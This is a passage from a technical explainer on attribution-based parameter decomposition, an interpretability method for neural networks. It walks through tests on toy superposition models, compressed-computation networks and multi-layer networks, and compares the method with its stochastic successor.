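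Sharkey justified calling these matrices the ground truth by telling Filan that they have the properties APD looks for. That makes the test partly circular, because it can show that training finds a decomposition that meets APD's criteria but not that those criteria are right. The columns have some independent support, though, because column 1 is the only part of *W* that ever multiplies feature 1.

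As with the earlier 2 × 3 matrix, singular value decomposition can't find this answer, because *W* has rank 2. In a regular pentagon, both singular values are about 1.58, so the decomposition doesn't favour any particular pair of pieces. One valid pair is the two rows of *W*, which respond to five and four features respectively. APD can return five pieces because it doesn't require their directions to be at right angles.

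### Measuring the match

Braun and colleagues used two measures to compare the learned components with the columns of *W*. The mean max cosine similarity measures direction. For each column of *W*, it finds the component whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction, then averages the similarities over all the columns:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_c \, \cos(P_{c,j},\, W_j)$$

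Here *n* is the number of features, W_j is column *j* of the target matrix, and P with subscripts *c* and *j* is column *j* of component *c*. The mean L2 ratio measures size, by comparing the lengths of the matched columns:

$$\text{ML2R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\|P_{c(j),j}\|}{\|W_j\|}$$

where c(j) is the component that matched column *j* best. Both measures are 1 for a perfect match. If the target column is (1, 0) and the best component has (0.89, 0.06) in that position, the similarity is 0.998 and the ratio is 0.89.

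That example is close to the result APD achieved on the small network. Braun and colleagues also tested a larger one, with 40 features in 10 dimensions. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues published scores on the same two models for stochastic parameter decomposition, which trains rank-1 pieces using random ablations:

| Model | APD similarity | APD length ratio | Stochastic similarity | Stochastic length ratio |
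|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the directions almost perfectly. A similarity of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4 degrees, and 0.996 to about 5 degrees. But APD's columns were 7% to 11% too short, while the later method's were within about 1% of the right length.

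Neither measure depends on what else a component contains, so a single component holding the whole of *W* would score a perfect 1 on both without separating anything. The scores therefore count as evidence only together with Braun and colleagues' plots of the small model, which show a separate component for each of the five columns.

The same scores are more informative for stochastic parameter decomposition. Each piece is a rank-1 matrix, whose columns all lie on one line, so it can't match two columns of the pentagon. In the small model, Bushnaq and colleagues started with 20 pieces. Five each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

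### The adjustment for the small model

APD's result on the toy model also depended on an adjustment that didn't help in other settings. APD normally calculates attributions from the target network's gradients, but here Braun and colleagues used the gradients of the network formed by summing the components. The two sets of gradients are the same once the components sum to the target weights, but they can differ a lot early in training, when the components are still close to random.

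Braun and colleagues expect that the small model was difficult because so many features interfere with each other in two dimensions. Sharkey similarly told Filan that vectors in a plane have little room to move around each other during training, but can usually do so in a space with more dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues had the same problem when training the original network, without any decomposition. They had to train each two-dimensional model several times and keep the best result, and found that even three dimensions made training much easier. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the test itself. But Sharkey said that finding good settings for the 40-feature model was still pretty hard, so having only two dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

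### Where the missing length went

In the small model, the components added up to *W* even though each matched column was about a tenth too short, so the missing tenth must be in other components. Removing the component for feature 1 would therefore leave some of the weights for feature 1 in the network.

Braun and colleagues compare this shrinkage to a known problem in sparse autoencoders, whose sparsity penalties can make the learned features too weak. Besides the trade-off with the simplicity loss described in the previous section, they suspect that interference contributes to the shrinkage in this model. Overlapping features add some noise to the target network's output, and the minimality loss rewards components for reproducing that noise, so each component may learn small amounts of other columns.

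The pentagon helps show when this could happen. When the columns have length 1, a bias of −0.31 removes all the interference from a single feature. But if only one feature is ever present at a time, the average error in copying the input is lowest with columns about 1.17 long and a bias of about −0.28. When feature 1 has a value of 1, the outputs for features 2 and 5 are then about 0.14 instead of 0. Column 1 alone gives exactly 0 for both, so it no longer reproduces the target network's output perfectly.

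A small amount of column 2 wouldn't fix this, though, because the bias would keep the output for feature 2 at zero until the component contained about two-thirds of that column. Small amounts are more useful when features 1 and 2 are both present but APD selects only the component for feature 1. In the target network, feature 2 raises the output for feature 1, and a component with a little of column 2 can reproduce some of that increase.

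Such omissions were probably common, because Braun and colleagues allowed fewer active components than active features. The small model had an average of 0.25 active features per input but only 0.211 active components, and the larger model had 2 active features but only 1 active component. This shortage could have made components more likely to share columns, although Braun and colleagues don't propose it as a cause.

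Stochastic parameter decomposition produces almost no shrinkage, which is consistent with all of these explanations. It neither penalizes the size of its pieces nor fixes how many are active, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference reduced the shrinkage.

### An identity matrix in the middle

In the original model, every part that APD should find belongs to a single feature. Sharkey's earlier example of a network that rotates its compressed input is harder, because all the features share the middle step. A simpler version replaces the rotation with an identity matrix, which leaves the compressed values unchanged:

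$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b)$$

With five features in two dimensions, the correct decomposition still has five components for the columns of *W*, plus a sixth that contains the whole identity matrix. The sixth has rank 2 and is active whenever any feature is present. Sharkey thought this version mattered because it requires thinking about computational steps rather than representations.

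He believed the team had tried this at some point but couldn't remember whether it had worked. He said it hadn't been a priority for the paper. He expected APD to be able to find the right answer and wanted to see that confirmed.

Bushnaq and colleagues later ran the test and reported that APD failed to find the mechanisms. They described models of this kind as unmanageably difficult for it. Stochastic parameter decomposition succeeded on both model sizes. In the small model, it found five pieces for *W* and two for the identity matrix, which is correct because a rank-2 matrix needs two rank-1 pieces. In the larger model, it found 40 pieces for *W* and 10 for the identity matrix. The similarity for the columns of *W* was 1.000 in both models, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031.

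APD may have failed because nobody found the right settings, but its objective may also be at fault. The idealised pentagon has a rival decomposition that resembles the false split of the doubling layer. It gives each feature's component its own piece of the middle step, which passes on only the part of the compressed values that lies along that feature's column. The five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so a sixth component contains −1.5 times the identity matrix to bring the total back to the identity.

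When only feature 1 is present, both decompositions reproduce the output exactly. The rival uses one component with a total rank of 2, while the correct one uses two components with a total rank of 3. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per unit of rank, the description takes 26 bits for the rival and 44 for the correct decomposition.

The rival decomposition gives wrong outputs when neighbouring features appear together. If features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, it gives 1.71 for each before the bias, instead of 1.31. But only about a tenth of non-empty inputs contain more than one feature, so APD's losses could still favour the rival overall. Under the later method's random ablations, the rival would give wrong outputs even on single-feature inputs, because leaving in part of the correcting component changes the output.

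It isn't known whether APD actually settled on anything like this rival. If it did, better tuning alone might not have solved the problem.

### Does the test check mechanisms or representations?

Filan also worried more broadly that Braun and colleagues' experiments seemed to be about representations. APD is supposed to find the steps of a network's computation, but in these models, success means finding one component for each input feature. He pointed out that a network could have mechanisms that don't represent any particular feature, or could need five mechanisms to represent a single one.

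Sharkey said he shared this concern. He thought representations and mechanisms were related but not perfectly interchangeable, and said the team had deliberately started with cases where the two coincide. The right answer is much easier to know in such cases than in a trained network that computes something in several steps.

The objection is strong for the original toy model. Its five columns are also five directions in the narrow layer, so, as Braun and colleagues note, finding the mechanisms also reveals the directions in which the network stores its features. A successful sparse autoencoder would return the same directions. The result shows that APD can handle superposition when decomposing weights, which singular value decomposition can't do, but it doesn't show that APD finds anything beyond what dictionary learning is designed to find.

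Braun and colleagues distinguish components from features in theory. They describe components as steps in the network's algorithm and suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. They hope this definition will solve an old problem with looser ones, which let "cat or car" count as a feature as easily as "cat". Under their definition, "cat or car" would count only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. The toy model can't test this proposal because each of its mechanisms corresponds to exactly one input feature by design.

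The identity matrix is a fairer test because its component is a step that all the features share. APD fails this test, which strengthens Filan's objection to the evidence for APD in particular. But the later method succeeds, suggesting that the problem doesn't apply to parameter decomposition in general, although an identity matrix is still a very simple step.

Filan also proposed testing APD on induction heads, which researchers already understand in some detail. Sharkey thought this should be possible in a toy model and was keen for someone to try it. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say that other researchers have since used parameter decomposition to identify induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task. This is better evidence that the approach can find mechanisms, because continuing an earlier sequence takes more than one step.

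Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate real connections between features from accidental ones, called interference, in a network where the interference is known. The toy model doesn't test this because every connection between different features in it is interference, so a method can safely discard them all. A harder test would include some real connections of about the same strength as the interference.

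## Test on a network with more functions than neurons

The toy model of superposition stores more features than its narrow layer has dimensions, but it doesn't have to compute much with them. For a harder case, Braun and colleagues trained a network to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The correct output for each of its 100 inputs is

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

so an input of 0.5 should give 1, and an input of −0.5 should give −0.5. Each input is present 1% of the time, with a random value between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero.

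The network starts by giving every input its own direction in a vector with 1,000 dimensions, called the residual stream. These directions are random, have length 1 and stay fixed during training. The 50 ReLU neurons read from the stream and add their results back to it, and the network then reads output *i* along the same direction that it used for input *i*:

$$\hat{y} = W_E^\top\big(W_E\, x + W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} W_E\, x)\big)$$

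The columns of W_E are the fixed directions. The residual stream carries each x_i to its own output, so the neurons only need to add the ReLU term. APD decomposes the two trained matrices, W_in and W_out.

Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than the established term, "computation in superposition". In theory, computation in superposition depends on sparse inputs, and they suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than the theory predicts, but their experiments were inconclusive.

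### The baseline and the neurons' contributions

An obvious baseline is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. Ignoring a function adds no error when its input is negative, because the ReLU term is then zero. When the input is positive, the squared error is x². This averages 1/6 over the range from −1 to 1, and since half of the functions are computed perfectly, the baseline's loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input.

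The trained network has a loss of about 0.06 and treats all 100 inputs roughly alike, but it computes none of the functions perfectly. For an input of 1, it outputs about 1.6 instead of 2. The stream supplies 1 of that, so the neurons supply only 0.6 of the 1 they should. Braun and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the squared-error loss. Larger output weights would bring the 1.6 closer to 2, but they would also amplify what the neurons add to the other 99 outputs, which is the source of most of the noise there.

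To find which neurons compute each function, Braun and colleagues multiply the weight from input *i* to a neuron by the weight from that neuron to output *i*. They call the product the neuron's contribution. A neuron with an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 0.4 contributes 0.2. When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the contributions of the neurons it switches on add up to the 0.6 above. In the trained network, several neurons contribute to each function and each neuron contributes to several functions, so splitting the network by neuron would not separate the functions.

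### What APD found

Braun and colleagues started with 130 components and trained them for 40,000 steps, giving the simplicity loss ten times the weight of the other losses. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons as the target network did for that function.

The components' contributions didn't exactly match the target network's. Some of the mismatch is desirable, because the target network's contributions include interference from other functions that share the same neurons, and a component for one function should leave this out. But the components' contributions were also too small overall, as in the previous test.

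Like the scores in the previous test, this comparison can show that a suitable component exists without showing what else that component does.

### Removing half of the components

In a second, more direct test, Braun and colleagues ran the network with 50 of its components removed at random. In one version they always kept the components for the inputs that were present, and in the other they always removed them. If the components are separate, the first version should barely change the output and the second should ruin it.

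This test samples the strict ablation condition from the section on faithfulness. With one input present, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 50 components from the other 99. Braun and colleagues did 10,000 runs with an input of 1 on feature 42. The output changed only slightly and kept its shape as long as the relevant component was in place, but the neurons' contribution to output 42 largely disappeared when that component was removed. On inputs drawn from the training data, removing unrelated components also caused no large increase in error, while removing the relevant ones did.

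The errors didn't form a single cluster in either version, though. Each histogram had two peaks, which Braun and colleagues explain by components that do part of a second job. Suppose the neurons should add 0.6 to output 7, but the component for function 7 supplies only 0.45 and the component for function 42 supplies the other 0.15. On an input of 1 to feature 7, the result depends on whether component 42 happens to be among those removed:

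| Component for function 7 | Component for function 42 | Output 7 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 1.60 | 0 |
| Kept | Removed | 1.45 | 0.02 |
| Removed | Kept | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Removed | Removed | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The first two rows produce the two peaks of the gentle version, and the last two produce the peaks of the harsh version. Apollo Research acknowledged this "mechanism mixing" when it announced the method.

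The test is limited because it removes components completely or not at all, and because random choices are unlikely to hit the most damaging combination. It still checks something that training didn't, because APD's sparse forward pass never includes leftover components.

### One function in two components, or two in one

Much of the mixing comes from *k*, the average number of components that APD may use per input. With 100 inputs that are each present 1% of the time, one is active on average, but Braun and colleagues set *k* to 1.28. They wanted almost every batch to have at least as many active components as active inputs, so that APD would never gain by making one component compute two functions.

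The drawback is that most batches have more components than they need, and APD uses the surplus to spread some functions over several components. Braun and colleagues showed this by presenting one input at a time. At *k* = 1.28 the error was low for every function, but when they allowed only one component per input, a noticeable share of the functions had large errors. Those functions also tended to use more components during normal operation. The spreading also accounts for much of the shrinkage, since a function's main component no longer has to supply the whole function.

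Training with *k* = 1 reduced the spreading, but more components ended up fully representing two functions, the opposite problem. At this setting, about half of the batches have more active inputs than the number of components APD may use, and combining two functions lets APD cover both with a single component. The simplicity loss penalizes such components for their higher rank, but evidently not enough to prevent them. Preliminary work suggested that restricting components to rank 1 would help, since a rank-1 input matrix reads only one direction.

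It is hard to tell how carefully the value of 1.28 was matched to the experiment, because the paper's appendices give two batch sizes. The passage justifying the choice mentions batches of 256, while the training details give 2,048 and list 1.28 × 2,048 = 2,621 active components. A batch of 256 has 256 active inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so 1.28 leaves a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations. In a batch of 2,048, the standard deviation is 45 and the margin is nearly 13 standard deviations. At that size, a *k* of 1.10 would have left a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations, with about a third as many active components beyond the average number of active inputs.

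Braun and colleagues' count may also be too high, because it assumes that every active input needs a component. Half of the active inputs are negative, and for those the neurons' ReLU term should be zero.

### Where the network's advantage came from

Two later papers disputed what the components in this network are supposed to do. The first, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025), traced the network's advantage over the baseline to an unintended feature of its design. Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, co-wrote the paper.

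Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, but not quite. Their overlaps are typically about 0.03 in size, so the stream carries a little of every input to every output. The neurons can improve the result by cancelling this leakage. Their real target is therefore

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E$$

where *M*, the mixing matrix, has zeros on its diagonal and small random numbers elsewhere. Bhagat and colleagues trained 50 neurons directly on this target, without a stream, and reproduced the original results. Random numbers in *M* gave similar behaviour, and a symmetric random matrix matched almost exactly. When they set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.

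A network with two functions and one neuron shows how an extra task can make the whole job easier. Without mixing, the network should return the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. If the neuron handles only the first function, the squared errors are 0 and 1. If it reads both inputs with weight 1 and writes to both outputs with weight 0.5, the network returns (0.5, 0.5) each time, and the squared errors are 0.5 and 0.5. The total is 1 either way, so sharing the neuron doesn't reduce the error.

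Now let *M* mix the inputs with a strength of 0.3. The targets become (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1), which point in more similar directions. A shared neuron that writes 0.65 to both outputs has a combined error of 0.49 on these targets. Mixing also creates small targets for negative inputs, where the neuron is off, and missing these adds 0.18, for a total of 0.67, which is still well below 1.

Whatever its weights, the full network's 50 neurons can only produce outputs within a 50-dimensional space. Without mixing, the 100 targets for single inputs of 1 are all at right angles to each other, so their squared errors must add up to at least 50. The baseline already achieves this minimum, so training can't improve on it for inputs with one active feature. With mixing, the targets are the columns of *I* + *M*, a matrix with singular values from roughly 0.3 to 1.5. The network can reproduce the 50 directions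 with the largest singular values and drop the other 50, which lowers the minimum total squared error to about 29.

Bhagat and colleagues found evidence of this in the trained weights. The neurons mostly read from and write to the space spanned by the 50 strongest singular directions of *I* + *M*, and the network hardly represents the other directions.

Braun and colleagues' network might still have learned a general way of sharing neurons, with the noise only helping training find it. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, and its loss went straight back to the baseline. They also varied the standard deviation of the entries in a random *M*. As it increased, the loss fell steadily until about 0.03, then rose again.

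They didn't fully work out the network's algorithm. They constructed weights from *M* alone by factorising it with one factor kept non-negative. These weights beat the baseline but not the trained network, and looked different from the trained weights.

Their experiments also resolve the earlier puzzle about sparsity. Networks trained on dense inputs give about half of the functions one neuron each, while networks trained on sparse inputs learn a different solution. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so the two solutions looked like a single one that worked at every sparsity.

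### The dispute over the output matrix

The second challenge concerns how APD split W_out. APD gave each of its 100 components a piece of both matrices, which implies that W_out contains a separate mechanism for every function. In the paper on stochastic parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether this was right or whether W_out was a single mechanism that writes the neurons' activations back to the stream, whichever function produced them.

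Their method supported the alternative. It split W_in into 100 rank-1 pieces, one for each input, and these matched the target network's contributions much more closely than APD's had. It split W_out into 50 pieces, but a single active input needed many of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the 50 pieces form one rank-50 component and that APD's answer was wrong, which they attribute to a poor choice of *k*. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also developed APD, so they were correcting their own result.

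The later method's result also depends on a setting, the weight of the penalty on active pieces. When the weight was too high, W_out broke up into roughly one piece per input, much as it had under APD. The researchers rejected that version because it reconstructed the network's output poorly. When the weight was too low, several pieces of W_in responded to the same input.

The network with two functions and one neuron gives an independent reason to agree with them. Its input weights can be split between two components because each weight multiplies a different input. But the neuron's output column, (0.65, 0.65), can't be split, because both functions need all of it. If each component contains the full column, the two add up to twice the original weights. If each contains half, they add up correctly, but either one alone produces only half the output.

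At full size, if 100 rank-1 pieces had to add up to the output weights of 50 neurons, each could supply on average only half of what its function needs. APD could have avoided this limit by using higher-rank pieces or by storing a negative correction in one of its 30 spare components, as in the false split of the doubling layer. Nobody has reported whether it did. If it did, *k* was not the only problem, because the simplicity loss permits such corrections.

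### Changing the loss

After Bhagat and colleagues' result, researchers lacked the test case they had wanted. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) obtained one in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* with a small change to the training. They removed the residual stream, so mixing could not help, and penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Their network has 100 inputs, each present 2% of the time, and 50 ReLU neurons. Its target is ReLU(x).

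The fourth power penalizes a few large errors far more than many small ones. In the network with two functions and one neuron, devoting the neuron to one function gives errors of 0 and 1, for a total of 1 under either loss. Sharing it between the two gives four errors of 0.5, and their fourth powers add to 0.25.

For 100 functions, the outcome depends on how much each active input must leak into the other outputs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit for linear readouts. If *F* features share *d* dimensions and each one comes out at full strength, the average squared leak into any other output is at least

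$$\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}$$

With 100 features and 50 dimensions this is 1/99. The table assumes that the network reaches this limit and spreads the leaks evenly. It gives the total error for a single input of 1, averaged over the functions:

| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power of error |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the functions perfect, half ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All functions at 50% strength | 0.50 | 0.063 |
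| All functions at 82% strength | 0.70 | 0.0056 |

Sharing neurons at best matches the baseline under squared error, but it does much better than the baseline under fourth-power error, where the best output size is 82% of the correct size. The trained network's outputs averaged 81% of the correct size, even though its training inputs often contained several active features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the network spread its errors over the 100 functions by dividing the standard deviation of the functions' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half of the functions have no error and the other half have equal errors. Training with squared error gave 0.999. Training with the fourth power of the error gave 0.03, and exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar values, so the low ratio doesn't require an exponent of exactly 4. The baseline's loss was about 28 times the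 trained network's. A stronger baseline, which adds a constant to the outputs of the ignored functions, had 26 times the trained network's loss.

They also worked out most of how the network does this. Each input strongly activates its own codeword, a set of usually five or six neurons and never more than seven. The weights to these neurons average 0.34, while the weights to all the others are about −0.02, so a positive input leaves the other neurons off. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords. The output matrix roughly reverses the input matrix, reading each function from the same neurons that encode it.

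To check that the codewords matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one input and placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was the codeword's. They then rebuilt the network from its codewords and only three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output matrix. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords they designed themselves did about as well, at 1.12 times, provided the overlap between codewords was as small as possible. They can't fully explain the remaining difference, which comes from variation in the individual weights.

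This looks much more like computation in superposition than the original network did, and the codewords resemble a construction that Hänni and colleagues had proposed in theory. Borobia and colleagues trained networks on the same task and found that, judged by the arrangement of their input weights, those trained with the fourth power came within 0.1% of the limit on leakage. Untrained random weights came within 2%, so being close to the limit is not evidence of learning. Training with the fourth power slightly increased the number of active features that a linear rule can reliably tell apart. For the hardest feature, the guarantee held with up to four features active in these networks and up to three in the random ones, but it didn't hold even for one in networks trained with squared error.

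### What the test still says about APD

The mixing result undermines the label on this experiment more than it undermines the split of W_in. Multiplying W_in by the embedding gives a matrix with 50 rows and 100 columns, in which column *i* multiplies only input *i*. The columns are the natural components for the same reason as in the toy model of superposition, regardless of what the neurons compute. APD found them, with some mixing, even though every neuron served several inputs and singular value decomposition could split the matrix into at most 50 pieces. The components also mostly survived random ablation. This is a real result, though it is close to what the previous test showed.

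The experiment no longer supports the claim that APD can separate more nonlinear computations than a network has neurons, because this network's advantage didn't come from computing more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. APD also appears to treat W_out incorrectly. This matters because each component is supposed to be a whole step of computation, joining input weights to output weights, which distinguishes APD from methods that work on one matrix at a time. Here the input half of each component was about right, but the output half probably belonged to a mechanism that all the functions share.

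Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to use their network to test APD and its successor, but they report no decompositions yet. The right decomposition of its output matrix, W_out, may also differ from the one Bushnaq and colleagues gave for the original network. A single positive input switches on at most seven neurons, so the output weights of the other 43 or more multiply zero and can be removed safely. Splitting W_out by neuron would then need about 5.5 rank-1 pieces per input. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per unit of rank, that comes to 99 bits, compared with 410 bits for a single rank-50 component.

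## Test on computations spread across layers

In both earlier tests, a method that decomposes one layer at a time could in principle have found the same answers as APD. Each APD component has an entry for every weight in the network, which should make a difference when a mechanism spans more than one layer.

Networks with a residual stream could easily learn mechanisms spread across layers. Each layer adds its results to the stream, so if a function needs 0.6 added to its output, one layer can add 0.4 and a later layer 0.2. Transcoders trained on each layer separately would return two latents, and researchers would have to work out that the two belong together. Crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, can find representations that span layers. But Braun and colleagues point out that crosscoders still decompose activations.

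### Two layers that share the work

Braun and colleagues reused the task from the previous section, with 100 functions and 50 neurons, but split the neurons evenly across two successive layers. The trained network behaved much like the one-layer version. They started APD with 200 components, which allowed for 100 to become inactive.

The surviving components mostly matched single functions, and they used the neurons in both layers that contributed most to those functions in the target network. The ablation test, which removes half of the components at random, also gave much the same results as before.

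More components carried two functions than in the one-layer network, though. The extra layer may not be the only reason, because the settings also changed. The simplicity loss had 10 times the weight of the minimality loss in the one-layer run but only 3.5 times in the two-layer run, which lowered the relative penalty for putting two functions in one component. Braun and colleagues report that these weights significantly affect the results.

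The choice of *k* probably helped APD to join the layers. One input feature is active on average, so a decomposition with separate components for each layer would need about two components per input, and Braun and colleagues set *k* to allow 1.28. Joining the layers also shortens the description. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per unit of rank, a function with a rank-1 input matrix and a rank-1 output matrix in each of the two layers takes 42 bits as one component and 52 bits as two. But APD doesn't minimise description length directly. With *k* above 2, it could have used all 200 components to give every function one component per layer, and Braun and colleagues don't report whether it would have. Researchers couldn't choose *k* to prevent this if they didn't know the network's mechanisms.

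### Limiting each matrix to rank 1

Choosing *k* again involved a trade-off in the two-layer network. APD spread some functions over several components when *k* was 1.28, and it put two functions into more of the components when *k* was 1. Braun and colleagues avoided both problems by limiting every matrix in a component to rank 1.

Suppose one function uses neurons 1 and 2 of a layer and another uses neurons 2 and 3. A component that computes both needs the input matrix on the left, which has rank 2. The closest rank-1 matrix is on the right:

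$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank-1 matrix still responds to both inputs, but it sends them to the same neurons in the same proportions, so the component can't compute both functions properly. This makes it safe to lower *k*, though the spreading almost disappeared even at *k* = 1.28. Braun and colleagues don't explain why, but a component that computes one function and a share of another also has to read two inputs, so the rank limit probably discourages spreading too.

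The rank-1 limit depends on knowing that every mechanism has rank 1 in each layer. It would break up the weekday rotation described earlier, and it may be wrong even for this network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the output matrices of the two layers together form a single component of rank 50, much as they had concluded for the one-layer network. If they are right, the limit split the input weights more cleanly but made the correct answer for the output weights impossible.

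### A network with weights set by hand

Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand, so that they would know the right answer by construction. Its inputs are a number *x* between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which is on 5% of the time. Each bit switches on one function of the form

$$F(x) = a\cos(bx + c) + d\sin(ex + f) + g$$

with its own randomly chosen constants. The network outputs the sum of the functions that are switched on.

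Ten ReLU neurons approximate each curve with straight segments. For example, ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 2) rises until *x* = 2 and then falls. Braun and colleagues picked each function's ten neurons at random, so they usually lay in both layers. No neuron serves more than one function, so APD only has to group the neurons correctly. The correct decomposition has four components, each with all the weights of one function's ten neurons.

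This proved harder than decomposing the trained network. Small changes to the settings led to very different results, and training used about a hundred times as many inputs as the two-layer run. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the published example from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions.

In that example, the selected components reproduced all four curves almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each component belonged to one function. But some components had weights where the target network has none. One component was missing its output weights in the second layer, and another was missing its output weights in the first, apparently because other components had absorbed them. The curves matched despite these errors in the decomposition, so either the missing weights mattered little or the extra ones made up for them.

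### Competing explanations for the errors

Braun and colleagues suggest two possible causes. APD may have trouble with this network because its weights were never trained. Alternatively, the cause may be the simplicity loss, which isn't fully independent of layers and may penalise weights too heavily for being in a layer on their own.

The simplicity loss could have this effect because of how it penalizes output weights. All the neurons write to the same output, so a component's output weights in one layer form a single row. At *p* = 1, the value used here, the penalty on that row is its length. Suppose components A and B each have a single output weight in the same layer, 3 for A and 4 for B. If B absorbs A's weight, its row becomes (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A's penalty falls by 3 and B's rises by 1, so the total falls by 2. The extra weight does not change the output when only B's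 function is switched on, because A's neurons stay off. The minimality loss should penalize the change, since A's function is now missing a weight, but the simplicity loss favors it.

Sharkey, as mentioned earlier, blamed the gradient attributions. He told Filan that this intuitively simple network "gave us a lot of grief". Each neuron reads both *x* and a control bit *c*, and one way to build such a neuron is

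$$\text{ReLU}(x + 10c - 12)$$

The neuron then outputs ReLU(*x* − 2) when the bit is on, and zero for every *x* up to 5 when it is off. With the bit on and *x* = 3, removing the neuron's input weights lowers its output by 1, but the gradient estimate of this drop is 3 + 10 = 13, an overestimate like the one in the earlier ReLU example.

It isn't clear that such errors caused the trouble. Once the components are correct, the neurons of a switched-off function have zero gradient, so APD would still rank the right components highest. Apollo Research's comparison with one-by-one removal, mostly on this network, also counts against Sharkey's explanation.

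A gate like this could cause problems even with perfect attributions. Suppose a half-trained component has the full weight for *x* but only half the weight for the control bit. If APD selects only that component, the neuron receives 3 + 5 − 12 = −4 and stays off. The gradient through it is then zero, so the minimality loss can't improve the weights leading into it. This would fit the suggestion that hand-set weights were the problem, but only if the real gates were similarly steep.

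Decomposing a network trained on the same four curves would help separate these explanations. Braun and colleagues report no such test, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test the later method on the hand-coded network.

### Three layers

Bushnaq and colleagues extended the trained network to three layers, with 17 neurons in each and 102 functions. They report that APD worked poorly with more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings. They give no scores for these attempts, so it is hard to judge how close APD came to succeeding.

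Stochastic parameter decomposition successfully split each layer's input matrix into 102 pieces, one per function, and the neurons' contributions closely matched those in the target network. It also separated the functions in the two-layer network, although the contributions there were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers don't understand. The later method wasn't fully reliable either, because its results for both networks depended on the random starting point.

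The later method's task was easier in one respect, because each piece lies in a single matrix and the method doesn't have to train components that cross layers. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the pieces themselves, which was straightforward because they knew which input each function used. A network with unknown mechanisms needs an automatic way of grouping pieces, such as the clustering method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026.

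Stochastic parameter decomposition still favours single layers, even though it works with separate pieces, because it penalises every active piece. A function that uses all three layers is penalised for three input pieces, while the same function in one layer would be penalised for one. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that both methods favour mechanisms within a single layer.

The output matrices of the three-layer network split into 51 pieces that were active for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues treat these as one component, a mechanism that spans all three layers, and say that APD missed its counterpart in the two-layer network. The only evidence that the pieces belong together is that they are always active together. Each output matrix writes its own layer's results to the stream and could do so without the others. The merging rule would still join them, as it might join the steering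 wheel and the speedometer in Filan's car.

### Working side by side or in sequence

Shi and colleagues write that APD has recovered representations spread across layers. The results on the two-layer network support this for the input weights, and those on the hand-coded network partly support it. The results on the three-layer network suggest that APD's success didn't extend much further.

None of these tasks requires the layers to work in sequence, though. In the hand-coded network, each neuron reads only *x* and a control bit and writes straight to the output, so all 40 neurons could be in one layer without changing the result. In the trained networks, later layers can read what earlier layers added to the residual stream, but the task doesn't require this, since a one-layer network can also perform it.

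The test therefore showed that APD can group weights from two layers that contribute to the same function in parallel, but not that it can recover a mechanism in which one layer depends on another's output. An induction head, for instance, typically relies on an earlier head to record which word came before each position. The toy transformer with induction heads mentioned earlier is closer to such a test, but researchers decomposed it with a successor to APD.

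## Computing cost, sensitivity to settings, and what later methods replaced

Braun and colleagues consider APD suitable only for toy models because it needs too much computing power and because finding settings that work often took them a lot of trial and error. Later methods dealt with both problems mainly by replacing parts of APD.

### Memory

Each APD component has an entry for every weight being decomposed, so storing 130 components takes about as much memory as storing 130 copies of those weights. The one-layer network that computes 100 functions has two trained matrices, with 50 × 1,000 and 1,000 × 50 entries, or 100,000 weights. The 130 components that Braun and colleagues trained on it therefore contain 13 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 52 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory.

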